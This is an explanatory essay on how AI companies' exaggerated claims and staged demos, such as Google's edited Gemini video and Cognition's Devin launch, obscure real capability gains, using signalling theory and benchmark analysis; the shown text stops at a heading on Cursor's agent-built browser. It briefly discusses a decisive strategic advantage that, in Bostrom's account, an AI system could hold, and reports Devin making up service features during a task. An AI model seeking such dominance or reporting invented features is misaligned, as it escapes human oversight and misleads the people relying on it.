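# How exaggerated AI claims and staged demos obscure real advances in capability

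## Why an AI company's announcement is weak evidence

An overclaim is a public statement that credits an AI system with more ability, autonomy or originality than it has. AI companies have made a number of overclaims since 2023, in edited videos, product launches and executives' posts, and have announced real advances in much the same words over the same period. Outsiders, meaning anyone without access to a company's internal systems and data, usually cannot tell the two apart on the day of the announcement. Most investors, rivals and officials are outsiders. If every company claims a breakthrough, the claim does not help them identify a company that has made one.

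Companies announce gains because announcements bring in money, customers and staff. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why AI firms do not simply work in secret, and its answers are mostly commercial: investors care about user growth and revenue, and a famous product makes hiring easier. These rewards depend on what the audience believes and can arrive before anyone tests the claim, so an inflated claim brings the same rewards as a true one until somebody checks it. Investors also feel pressure to skip the checking. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes hype as creating the impression that an opportunity is about to close, which pushes people to commit money quickly.

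### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that brings its speaker no greater penalty if it is false than if it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard analysis, which models a well-informed speaker and a listener whose decision affects them both. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains the idea with a job applicant, Sally, and an employer with two openings, one demanding and one easy. If Sally would be bored in the easy job when her ability is high and overwhelmed in the demanding one when it is low, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can monitor performance well, so that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will say "my ability is high" whether or not it is true, and the employer learns nothing.

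Crawford and Sobel analyzed the case in between, where the speaker wants to be overrated, but only by a limited amount. If abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a speaker wants to be rated 0.1 above her true ability, she cannot convey an exact figure, because the listener would expect padding and subtract it, and she would then pad more. She can still choose between two coarse messages, "low" and "high", with the line between them at 0.3. A listener who understands this will rate a "low" speaker at 0.15 and a "high" speaker at 0.65, the averages of the two groups. A speaker whose true ability is 0.3 wants a rating of 0.4, which is halfway between those ratings, so either message suits her equally well. Speakers with less ability than her prefer "low", and those with more prefer "high".

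So the listener learns something, but less than the speaker knows. The line between "low" and "high" is at 0.5 minus twice the desired exaggeration. If speakers want a rating 0.25 too high, the line drops to zero, every speaker says "high", and the listener learns nothing from the word. More generally, the further apart the interests of speaker and listener are, the less the listener can learn from a message.

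An AI company wants investors to rate it highly whatever the truth, so its announcements are weak evidence, though not worthless, because false claims can bring lawsuits, angry customers and resignations. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) added a penalty that grows with the size of the lie to the Crawford–Sobel model and found that almost every speaker still exaggerates. Listeners expect this and discount what they hear, so on average they are not fooled. But they also discount true reports, so a firm that tells the plain truth is underrated, which gives even honest firms a reason to exaggerate.

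In Kartik's model, listeners can still tell weaker speakers apart by how much they claim, but the strongest speakers cluster at the highest messages because no higher claim is available. Applied to AI, the model implies that a company that had really pulled ahead could not distinguish itself by its claims, because its nearest rivals would already be making the same ones.

### Costly signals and checkable evidence

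A company can also back its claims with a costly signal, which is an act that a party without the claimed ability could not afford or would not find worth doing. The idea goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which gives a numerical example. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the first group *y* and the second group only *y*/2, in money and effort together. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold *y*\* and 1 to everybody else. Reaching the threshold raises the wage by 1, so the less productive workers stay away if *y*\* is above 1, and the more productive ones enrol if *y*\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

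The sorting works only because education is easier for the able. If it were equally hard for everyone, both groups would make the same choice and the employer couldn't tell them apart. Expense alone is therefore weak evidence. A lavish launch event costs a company the same whether or not the product works. A contract under which customers pay only when the system finishes the job is a much better signal, because it costs the company little if the system works and a great deal if it doesn't.

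*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signalling theory to AI developers' good intentions rather than their technical ability, but one difficulty it describes applies to both. Developers can send some signals without changing much about what they do, while more demanding signals may be incompatible with staying competitive. A company with a real advance may therefore decide that proving it would put the company at too great a disadvantage.

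Outsiders don't have to trust a company when they can test its evidence themselves, as they can with running code or a computer-checked proof. A company can withhold such evidence but cannot easily fake it. In theory, that is enough to bring out the truth even when the company's interests conflict sharply with its audience's, through a process economists call unravelling. The firm with the best results publishes them, and listeners lower their opinion of every firm that stayed silent. The best of the silent firms then gains by publishing too, and so on, until listeners treat silence as an admission of having nothing.

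*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008), a review of this theory, begins with a share offering at which the firm's officers present audited accounts, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of new technology. The accounts deserve more trust than the demonstration because an auditor has checked them, while the audience at the demonstration sees what the officers chose to show. A demonstration becomes checkable when someone other than the presenter chooses the task.

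Unravelling also works less well in AI than in the textbook, because a missing test result could mean either a weak system or a strong one that the company is keeping quiet to protect it from theft or to avoid spurring rivals. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them, and argue that firms may increasingly hold back public releases for competitive gain. Developers are also disclosing less about their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures this disclosure, fell from 58 to 40, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index as cited in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

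### How far a claim should move belief

The likelihood ratio puts a number on the strength of evidence. It is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Someone looking for a flat reads "quiet street" in a listing. Suppose 90 of every 100 listings for flats on quiet streets use the phrase, and so do 75 of every 100 on noisy ones. The ratio is 90/75, or 1.2. To update a belief, multiply the odds held beforehand by the ratio:

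odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If half the flats in town are on quiet streets, the odds that a flat is on one start at 1 to 1. The listing moves them to 1.2 to 1, which raises the probability from 50% to about 55%. Suppose the flat-hunter instead stands outside at eleven on a Saturday night and hears nothing, which happens 80% of the time on quiet streets and 10% of the time on noisy ones. Hearing nothing is 8 times as likely on a quiet street, so it would raise the probability from 50% to about 89%.

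Every inflated announcement by one AI company makes an accurate announcement by another weaker evidence. Similarly, a rental listing that promises a quiet street is weak evidence mostly because landlords on noisy streets promise the same thing. If they stopped, the promise would become strong evidence, even though the honest landlords had changed nothing.

An announcement with a likelihood ratio close to 1 leaves belief roughly where it was, so it doesn't count against the claim either. Deciding that an AI advance is false because companies always talk like that is a mistake, like reading "quiet street" in a flat listing and concluding that the street must be noisy. The odds that the claim was true before the announcement can matter as much as the announcement itself.

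### What a decisive lead is

Misjudging who is ahead in AI could do far more harm than the financial loss from misjudging an ordinary product, if the lead were large enough. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's reading-group summary of one chapter, defines this as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A shorter term is "decisive lead", meaning a technological advantage large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals. The holder could be a company, a state or, in Bostrom's account, an AI system.

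Researchers disagree about whether anyone will ever have a decisive strategic advantage. In a dissent published with Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that rivals may catch up by stealing the leader's model. But in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) pointed out that a lead's value depends on the pace of progress. If progress were 100 times faster than during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of about four months would be equivalent to a 30-year lead then. A project could build up such a lead by keeping its own discoveries private while using others' public ones.

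If a decisive lead is possible, it matters a great deal whether outsiders see it coming, because legislatures, rival states and the public can respond only to what they have noticed. Stix and colleagues warn of companies accumulating power undetected. Under one proposal for keeping the peace between states, each would deter the others from building superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that this assumes they can detect the attempt. Secrecy is the obvious threat to detection, but hype is another. The essay on secret intelligence explosions raises the possibility that an employee's true public warning would be "brushed aside as AI hype".

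### Four kinds of overclaim

Overclaims about AI come in four kinds, which call for different checks.

A staged demo is one that someone has edited, selected or assisted so that a system seems to do something it did not do as shown. Google's edited Gemini video of December 2023 is an example. Even without editing or assistance, a system that succeeds one time in twenty looks flawless if the company films until it works and posts only that take. Outsiders with access to the system can expose this by running it on their own tasks.

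People were passing off human work as a machine's long before AI. The Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "automaton" built in 1770, had a human player inside its cabinet. Human help in AI demos tends to be less dramatic. Engineers choose a suitable task, rewrite the instructions after each failure, or repair the output before anyone sees it. The company may honestly show excellent output and misstate only who did the work. Testing the output will not reveal this, so outsiders need a record of the work, such as logs or a version history.

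An overstated result is a real result that its makers describe as more than it is. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) call one way of doing this "glosslighting". A speaker uses a familiar word that also has a narrow technical definition, lets the audience hear the everyday meaning, and retreats to the definition when challenged. One of their examples is "reasoning". The title of an influential paper on prompting models to write out intermediate steps affirmed that the network was reasoning, but the paper itself left that question open. LaCroix and colleagues do not think glosslighting requires intent to deceive. Their criticism applies to the description, not the model's performance. A model that solves a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps has still solved it. Readers usually need to know the subject to separate the result from its description.

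The last kind is the forecast too distant to test. Belsunces Gonçalves coined the term "deep hype" for promises of civilisational transformation set so far into an undefined future that nobody can verify them now. Ordinary hype tends to fade when a product disappoints, but deep hype can keep attracting investment for much longer because it sets no date by which the promise must be met. Belsunces Gonçalves treats artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can, as the leading example and as a kind of fiction. Calling it fiction goes further than the definition allows, since a forecast that nobody can test today may still come true.

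A dated forecast is easier to check, but only if it also says what would count as success. Stix and colleagues record that in March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Axios reported that in late January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs the company's programming tool Claude Code, put the AI-written share of code inside Anthropic at "pretty much 100%". Whether that figure bears out the forecast depends on whose code Amodei meant, and the figure itself comes from the company.

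## Google's edited Gemini video, December 2023

On 6 December 2023 Google announced Gemini, a family of AI models that accept images, audio and video as well as text. The same day it published a video, "Hands-on with Gemini: Interacting with multimodal AI", in which Gemini seemed to watch a person's hands and chat about what they were doing. The video had a million views within about a day, according to TechCrunch. Gemini had produced the answers, but from still pictures and typed instructions.

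### What viewers saw

Boing Boing (2023) described the video on launch day, before the press had questioned it. Someone draws a squiggle, and a synthetic voice calls it a squiggly line. As the drawing grows, Gemini says it looks like a bird and then, once waves surround it, a duck. The person produces a blue rubber duck and asks whether it would float. Gemini says it isn't sure what the duck is made of but, after hearing it squeak, says it will float. Later Gemini invents a geography game, follows a paper ball under three shuffled cups, and plays rock-paper-scissors. Boing Boing predicted that the released product would leapfrog ChatGPT if it was this powerful.

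That was a fair reading of the footage. To do all this live, a model would have to follow moving video, understand speech and reply almost at once. ChatGPT's voice mode at the time could not process video and was much slower to reply. OpenAI later reported average delays of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with the stronger GPT-4.

### What Google did

Google filmed the hands first. Its researchers then gave Gemini still frames from the footage with typed prompts. They picked the best exchanges and edited them together with synthesised speech, according to an Ars Technica report carried by Assembly.

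*How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on Google's developer blog, published many of the prompts on launch day. The rock-paper-scissors scene shows how much the prompts matter. In the video, a hand silently makes a series of gestures, and Gemini, without being asked anything, quickly says, "I know what you're doing! You're playing Rock, Paper, Scissors!"

Chen began by giving the model one photograph at a time. It described the open hand as a right hand with the fingers spread, the fist as a person knocking on a wooden door, and the two extended fingers as a common symbol for the number two. When Chen put all three photographs into a single prompt and typed, "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game," the model identified the game.

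A person had chosen three clear frames, put them side by side and told the model what kind of answer to look for. The model still had to recognise three hand shapes and recall which game uses them. That took real ability, but much less than a live system would have needed to pick the relevant moments out of continuous footage and notice that the gestures belonged together.

The model had similar help in other scenes. For the cup trick, Chen numbered the cups, gave the model a way of writing down where the ball was, and worked through two swaps before asking about a third. Chen also admitted that the model sometimes failed, especially when two empty cups were swapped, but the video shows only a success. In another scene, the speaker asks whether drawings of the sun, Saturn and the Earth are in the right order. The typed prompt in Chen's post also included an instruction to consider their distance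 from the sun. BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Google showed the model a still image of the duck and typed that it squeaked when squeezed.

The map game is the least accurate scene. In the video, the person asks Gemini to come up with a game, and Gemini suggests "guess the country". But as the BBC pointed out, Gemini did not invent the game. The prompt in Chen's post already contains the rules: the model should think of a country and give a clue, and the player will point to a map. It also includes a sample round with one wrong guess and one right one. The model did write its own clue, about kangaroos and koalas, and could tell from a still image whether a finger was on Australia.

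### How it came out

Google had disclosed some of this. Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo* quotes the video's opening text, which mentions "showing it a series of images". A caption reads "Sequences shortened throughout". In the YouTube description, Google stated that it had reduced latency (the delay before each reply) and shortened the outputs. But viewers had to click "more" to read this, as the lawyer Gonzalo Mon noted in *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry* (2024). The link to Chen's post was also there.

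None of these notices disclosed that the model had received no speech or moving video as input. The line about latency misled viewers further by implying that the same conversation had taken place, only more slowly.

Within about a day, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson had asked Google about the video, and a spokesperson had replied that the company made it by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Olson (2023), in *Google's Gemini Is Impressive But OpenAI Still Leads This Race*, called the video "a feat in spin" by a company that ChatGPT had caught off guard a year earlier. Some AI experts were already suspicious, because running a stream of images through such a large model in real time took too much computing power to be practical. TechCrunch then compared the scenes with Chen's prompts and called the video fake. A question to the press office and a careful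 reading of Google's own blog were enough to expose the video without access to the model.

### Google's defence

Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the Gemini project, replied to critics on X that the prompts and outputs were all real, though "shortened for brevity", and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like" (The Decoder, *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo*, 2023). Vinyals also posted a recording of similar prompts running in Google's developer software. On 11 December Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Google Assistant and the Bard chatbot, went further, telling a conference audience that the video was "completely real" (Robison, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, 2023).

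The evidence supports the claim about the outputs. Even TechCrunch accepted that Gemini appeared to have generated the responses, and Vinyals's recording also indicates that it could.

Google's claim to the BBC that the voiceover came directly from the typed prompts is weaker, because the video left out words that made the tasks easier. For example, cutting "Hint: it's a game" saves a second or two and makes an assisted answer look unassisted. In Vinyals's recording, the model answered the planets question without the remark about distance from the sun, but only after being told in an opening prompt that it was an expert on planets.

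Google called the video "hands-on". If it had labelled the video an illustration of future products, that would have been a good defence, and TechCrunch's writer thought nobody would have minded. Hsiao's audience would not have understood "completely real" to mean an illustration of what a product could look like.

An advertising watchdog later inquired about the video. Nine months after the launch, BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) reported that Google had agreed to remove the video from search results and keep it viewable alongside the blog post that explains it. The watchdog did not rule on whether the video was misleading.

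### The exam score

Google's launch also included a misleading comparison of test scores. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) announced that Gemini Ultra, the largest version, had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and was the first model to outperform human experts on it. OpenAI's published score for GPT-4 was 86.4%, which is 3.6 points lower, but the two models were tested under different conditions.

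OpenAI and Google tested their models differently. OpenAI had used the standard "5-shot" method, in which the model sees five solved questions before answering a new one. Google had Ultra write out 32 separate chains of reasoning for every question. If enough of them agreed, Google counted the majority answer. If they didn't, it discarded all 32 and used the answer the model gave without any written reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement for each model using a batch of questions separate from the test.

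The Gemini Team's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), has the scores for a fairer comparison:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) |
| One direct answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains of reasoning | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 32 chains, or the direct answer if they disagree | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Ultra is ahead only in the last row. Google's method raised Ultra's score by 6.3 points over the five-example test, more than the 3.6-point lead implied by the headline figures. Most of the gain came from the rule for ignoring the chains when they disagreed, which did not improve GPT-4's score. The claim that Ultra outperformed human experts depends on the same method. The benchmark's creators estimated expert performance at 89.8%. Ultra scored 0.2 points above that with Google's method and about 6 points below it with five examples.

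The report made a similar comparison on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. It put Ultra more than five points ahead of the previous best model, GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. But Ultra's 62.4% came from a majority vote over 32 attempts, while GPT-4V's 56.8% came from a single attempt. With one attempt each, Ultra still led with 59.4%, the figure Pichai and Hassabis used in their post.

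Google disclosed all of these numbers. The Decoder, which had noticed the MMLU mismatch by 8 December, judged the two models to be about equal.

Other companies have done the same. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan gives several examples. OpenAI compared GPT-4o's 88.7% on MMLU, achieved by writing out its reasoning, with scores from rivals that had not done so. Tested the same way as the rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4's scores from a year earlier, although a newer GPT-4 beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks both had taken. Chan had used both models and still thought Opus was slightly better, so a flawed comparison can support a correct conclusion. Chan advises disregarding differences of less than a point and reading the specific claims, which are "almost always correct" even when the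 headline misleads.

In one of Chan's examples, a company understated its model's effect. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon, and divided the task into five stages. By Chan's account, the improvements across the stages added up to a statistically significant effect. But OpenAI treated the stages as five unrelated tests, which set a much stricter standard for each, and reported no significant effect. Outsiders who routinely discount companies' claims about their models would have underestimated the effect even further.

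### When the real thing arrived

Four months after the video, Gizmodo's *Google's Gemini Demo* described the capabilities it showed as "still nowhere close to reality". A month later, Google and OpenAI both demonstrated something very similar. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI announced GPT-4o, which replied to speech in 0.32 seconds on average. OpenAI showed the model live, and its announcement, reprinted by Notebookcheck, said that every video on the page ran at normal speed.

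Google followed on 14 May with Project Astra, an assistant that answers spoken questions about whatever a phone's camera is pointing at. Jones (2024) reported the launch, and Gizmodo Australia noted that Google had used a recording, whereas OpenAI had performed live. Google DeepMind said on its *Project Astra* page that it had filmed each demo "in one continuous take, in real-time". A continuous take rules out the kind of editing Google used in December, although the company still chooses the task and the take. In Google's *I tried 8 of our newest AI products and updates*, a staff writer describes playing Pictionary with Astra, a task similar to the duck scene in the December video. Astra wouldn't guess from a circle alone, recognised a stick figure once there were lines below the circle, and identified a figure holding up a skull as Hamlet.

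Google released live audio and video to the public with its Gemini 2.0 Flash model on 11 December 2024, and OpenAI released its version the next day (Willison, 2024). Willison, a programmer, pointed his phone at some chickens and told ChatGPT their names, and it later identified each one in the same conversation. OpenAI is unlikely to have prepared for that test. At first only paying subscribers had ChatGPT's video feature, and VentureBeat reported that users in the EU would not get it. Google's edited video therefore appeared about five months before the first public demonstrations and a year before the public could use anything similar.

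In December 2023 an outsider could rightly have concluded that Gemini understood images well. Chen had published the prompts and answers, and in Google's own tests Ultra beat GPT-4V on all eight image benchmarks. The claim was also plausible because GPT-4 already had similar abilities. From 13 December developers could try Gemini Pro, the mid-sized version, themselves.

Google edited the delays out of the video, so viewers couldn't tell whether the model took half a second or a full minute to reply. The video therefore wasn't evidence that Gemini could respond quickly or converse fluently. The revelation that it had been edited also didn't show that live conversation was far off, and by May 2024 live conversation was possible.

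## Devin, sold as the first AI software engineer

On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin, a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little human help). Devin had its own command line, code editor and web browser. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Scott Wu (2024) said that Cognition had given Devin "real jobs on Upwork", a marketplace for freelancers, "and it could do those too!" He also reported a record score on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, and said the company had raised $21 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Founders Fund. Anyone who wanted to try Devin had to join a waiting list.

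The title "AI software engineer" describes a substitute for an employee, and the press read it that way. Bloomberg's headline was "Gold-Medalist Coders Build an AI That Can Do Their Job for Them", referring to medals that Cognition's founders had won in programming contests. Gergely Orosz, in *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*, saw a commercial reason for the title. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers work, already had more than 1.3 million paying users, and another similar assistant would have struggled to get noticed. Orosz wrote that start-ups in this market "need outlandish claims to grab attention". He also looked for Devin's work on Cognition's own website and found none.

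### The benchmark record

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 problems from popular open-source Python projects. Each one pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request filed on the code-sharing site GitHub) with the change that programmers later made to resolve it. The AI system gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own change. A program then applies that change and runs a set of tests, at least one of which failed before the human fix and passed after it. The system gets credit only if every test passes.

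Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), published three days after the launch, gave Devin's results on 570 problems, a random quarter of the benchmark. Devin had up to 45 minutes for each problem and had to find the right files to edit itself. It solved 79, or 13.86%. The best earlier score was 4.80%, by Anthropic's Claude 2, which was given a list of the exact files to edit. When a simple search program picked the files instead, Claude 2 scored 1.96%.

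Devin's score was seven times the lower figure and almost three times the higher one. Neither comparison is like for like, because the earlier models wrote an answer without running anything, while Devin could explore the whole project, run tests and try again. Of its successes, 72% took more than ten minutes. Some of the gain must have come from letting a model work this way, but outsiders couldn't tell how much. The Decoder's *Cognition unveils AI powered software developer Devin for better programming* noted that Cognition had said little about which models Devin used, and that the comparison left out newer ones such as Claude 3 and GPT-4 Turbo.

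Cognition tested Devin on only a quarter of the problems, but random sampling could have moved the score by only about three percentage points either way, much less than the gap to 4.80%. Cognition also published Devin's code changes and its testing program, so anyone could rerun the tests and confirm that the changes worked. But outsiders could not check whether Devin had seen the human fixes, which were on the public internet. They had to rely on Cognition's statement that it had deleted later versions of the code from Devin's copy and looked through the successful runs for signs of copying.

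Devin's record was a real advance, but Devin still failed on six of every seven problems, too many to justify calling it a software engineer. In one failure Cognition described, Devin was asked to add the same option to every dataset in a software library. It changed several and missed two.

### The Upwork job

Cognition's evidence for the Upwork claim was a video called "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle". In April 2024, about a month after the launch, the software developer Carl Brown criticized it on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* recounts his criticism. 80.lv's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* covers it in more detail and adds points from Devansh, a machine learning engineer.

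The client wanted to run some computer-vision models from a public code repository, and the listing asked for "detailed instructions on how to do it in an EC2 instance in AWS" (a server rented from Amazon). Cognition gave Devin only the listing's first sentence, about running the models, and told it to "figure it out". Devin wrote code, ran a model and compiled a report on the results, but it didn't write the instructions because Cognition hadn't asked for them.

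Along the way Devin found and fixed its own mistake in a file it had created. The fix looked like a repair to the client's code, but the file was not in the client's repository. Correcting its own mistakes is useful, and much of Devin's success on SWE-bench probably depended on it, but this fix is no evidence that Devin could find faults in someone else's code.

Timestamps in Devin's chat window showed that the work stretched over many hours, though the video made it look quick. Brown did what the client had actually asked for in about 30 minutes. The timestamps would include any time Devin spent waiting for a person to reply, so the difference in working time may be smaller. Devansh also noticed the words "road damage" in the Upwork search box, which suggests that Cognition had searched for a particular kind of job. 80.lv fairly points out that companies often pick their examples for promotional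 material. Brown also objected that Cognition had promised viewers they would see Devin earn money, but the footage shows no client accepting the work or paying for it.

The claim that Devin could do real Upwork jobs was therefore false for the job Cognition chose to show. The caption in Wu's post was accurate, because it said only that Devin wrote and debugged code to run a computer-vision model, sampled the data and compiled a report. Brown did not need access to Devin to find the difference. He compared the video with the client's listing and the public repository, much as reporters had compared Google's Gemini video with Google's own blog post. 80.lv's article contains no reply from Cognition. It still describes Devin as powerful and attributes the damage to the presentation to a human mistake.

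### Twenty tasks at Answer.AI

Cognition made Devin generally available on 10 December 2024, according to Cognition's blog. The following month a team at the AI company Answer.AI published an account of using it for their own work. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, described 20 tasks and how each one went:

| Type of task | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
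|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 14 | 3 |

In the first success, Devin copied data from Notion, a note-taking and database service, into a Google spreadsheet. It read the documentation for both products and told the user which menus to click to grant access. The job took about an hour, including a few minutes of the user's time.

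In one of the failures, the user asked for a minimal example of a colour theme for web pages, and Devin produced a page that seemed fine. When the user tried to modify the theme, nothing changed, because all the colours on the page came from the default theme. In an inconclusive case, the user wanted several applications in a single deployment on Railway, a service for running web applications. Railway doesn't support this, but Devin spent more than a day trying and made up Railway features.

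The team couldn't predict which tasks Devin would fail, and this bothered them more than the failures themselves. Devin failed at tasks similar to its early successes. A tool that reliably does 15% of a programmer's tasks saves time if the programmer knows which tasks to hand over. Otherwise, somebody has to check everything, and checking can take longer than doing the work. One team member spent several hours trying to get a feature working with Devin, gave up, and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes.

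The table shows no successes among the nine tasks on existing code, which suggests a pattern, but there were only three successes in total. By chance alone, all three would fall outside those nine tasks about one time in seven.

The test was too small to pin down Devin's success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36% on tasks like these, given three successes in 20. The same people chose the tasks, used Devin and graded it, without fixed criteria. They counted one piece of research as a success although its code was not fully correct. At least six of the 14 failures involved nbdev or FastHTML, programming tools that Answer.AI develops and that many programmers have never used. Husain reported that Devin struggled with the company's tools even with plenty of documentation. He had less trouble with Cursor, a code editor in which the programmer directs the AI step by step.

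Devin's 15% success rate in Answer.AI's test is close to its 13.86% on SWE-bench. The match is partly a coincidence because the tasks were so different, but anyone who had relied on Cognition's benchmark score instead of its slogan would have expected roughly these results. Some of the coverage then exaggerated Devin's failures. TweakTown's headline figure of 85% counts the three inconclusive tasks as failures, although Answer.AI counted only 14 of the 20 tasks (70%) as failures.

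### From $21 million to $26 billion

Cognition kept working on Devin and found customers for it. The company raised more than $400 million in 2025 at a valuation of about $10 billion, and over $1 billion more in May 2026 at a valuation of $26 billion. The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at that time at $492 million and lists Citi, Goldman Sachs, Mercedes-Benz and the US military among its clients. By August, annualised revenue was approaching $1 billion, according to Turing Post.

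The valuations reflect what investors believe, and investors also believed in Devin in March 2024. Revenue is better evidence because a business that finds the product useless can stop paying, but it doesn't measure Devin alone, since Cognition also sells Windsurf, a code editor. Cognition builds its products on models from several AI labs, so some of the improvement since 2024 is due to those labs.

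### Factoring RSA-260

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X, followed by the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is a 260-digit (862-bit) number from a list that RSA Security published as a challenge. Each number on the list is the product of two secret primes, and RSA encryption is safe only as long as nobody can work out such primes from their product. The previous record, the factoring of RSA-250, was set in 2020. Emmanuel Thomé, who was on the team that set it, expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation.

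Anyone could check Lu's result. *New RSA number factored*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, printed both factors the same day, and a computer can divide the RSA number by either one in a fraction of a second.

It was less clear how Lu did it. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that the feat "seemingly did not make use of any AI", but acknowledged some conflicting reports. Lu credited "good old paper and pencil", and a colleague said he spent at least seven months testing primes "by hand". The magazine presumed that Lu had divided RSA-260 by randomly chosen primes until one worked. That method was hopeless, because there are more than 10^127 primes with 130 digits.

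Lu published a technical account on 9 September, which kjfriedo summarises for the Czech technology site Root.cz in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Lu had used a well-known algorithm, the general number field sieve, which looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the target. For 91, the numbers 10 and 3 work because their squares, 100 and 9, both leave a remainder of 9. So 91 must divide 100 − 9, which equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), giving the factors 7 and 13.

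Finding such a pair directly is infeasible for a 260-digit number. The algorithm instead collects billions of relations between numbers that break down into small primes, a stage called sieving. It then uses linear algebra to find a combination of relations that produces two squares. Lu's computation gathered 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct.

Devin agents helped Lu adapt CADO-NFS, an open-source program for the algorithm, to run on GPUs, chips also used to train AI models. They also helped tune its settings and organise the computation. The job used about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, and the main computation took about two weeks. Lu estimated that sieving had become about ten times cheaper than with the best method publicly known before. He stressed that this was faster engineering, not a new mathematical attack on RSA.

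Weis (2026) soon used another company's model, Anthropic's Claude, to factor an 896-bit challenge number, and published the factors on 19 September in *RSA-896*. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, adds that Weis works at Anthropic and ran the computation on idle GPUs. Neither record threatens the 2048-bit keys now in common use. Cook's post estimates that breaking one would take roughly ten billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260.

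The factors prove that somebody factored RSA-260, but they do not show how much of the work Devin did. Outsiders have to rely on Lu's description for that, as they relied on Cognition's video in 2024. Lu was also an expert user, who had found a factor of a number with more than 25 million digits in 2019, so the result does not show that Devin could have done the job alone. Even so, speeding up specialist mathematical software is much harder than the tasks Devin failed at Answer.AI, where it got stuck trying to collect a list of papers from Google Scholar.

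### Did the sceptics miss it?

There is no good evidence on whether people who dismissed Devin in 2024 were slow to notice its progress. A few programmers commenting online in 2026 said they had not heard of Devin since the scandal, but they are too few to generalise from. Investors and large companies had not lost interest.

Some early observers distrusted the videos without dismissing the product. In *On Devin* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz assumed that Cognition had carefully picked its demos but still thought Devin was the real thing. Orosz was right that Cognition had oversold a prototype, but he also doubted that AI developers would ever do most of the work, and treated the idea as something start-ups had to say. That doubt looks much weaker now that Anthropic reports that AI writes nearly all of its code. Scientific American's report on RSA-260 is the clearest case of Devin getting too little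 credit, and Lu's joke about paper and pencil explains it better than any memory of the Upwork video does.

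## Cursor's web browser written by AI agents

On 14 January 2026 Cursor, the company behind the AI code editor of the same name, described an attempt to have hundreds of coding agents together write one large program, a web browser called FastRender, in the programming language Rust. Cursor engineer Wilson Lin wrote in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the aim was to find out how far agents could get with projects that normally take human teams months.

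A browser is a demanding test. It has to turn HTML (a page's content), CSS (its appearance) and JavaScript (the programs that run inside it) into something a person can use. Lin chose it because public standards define what a browser should do and anyone can see how well it works.

### How the agents divided the work

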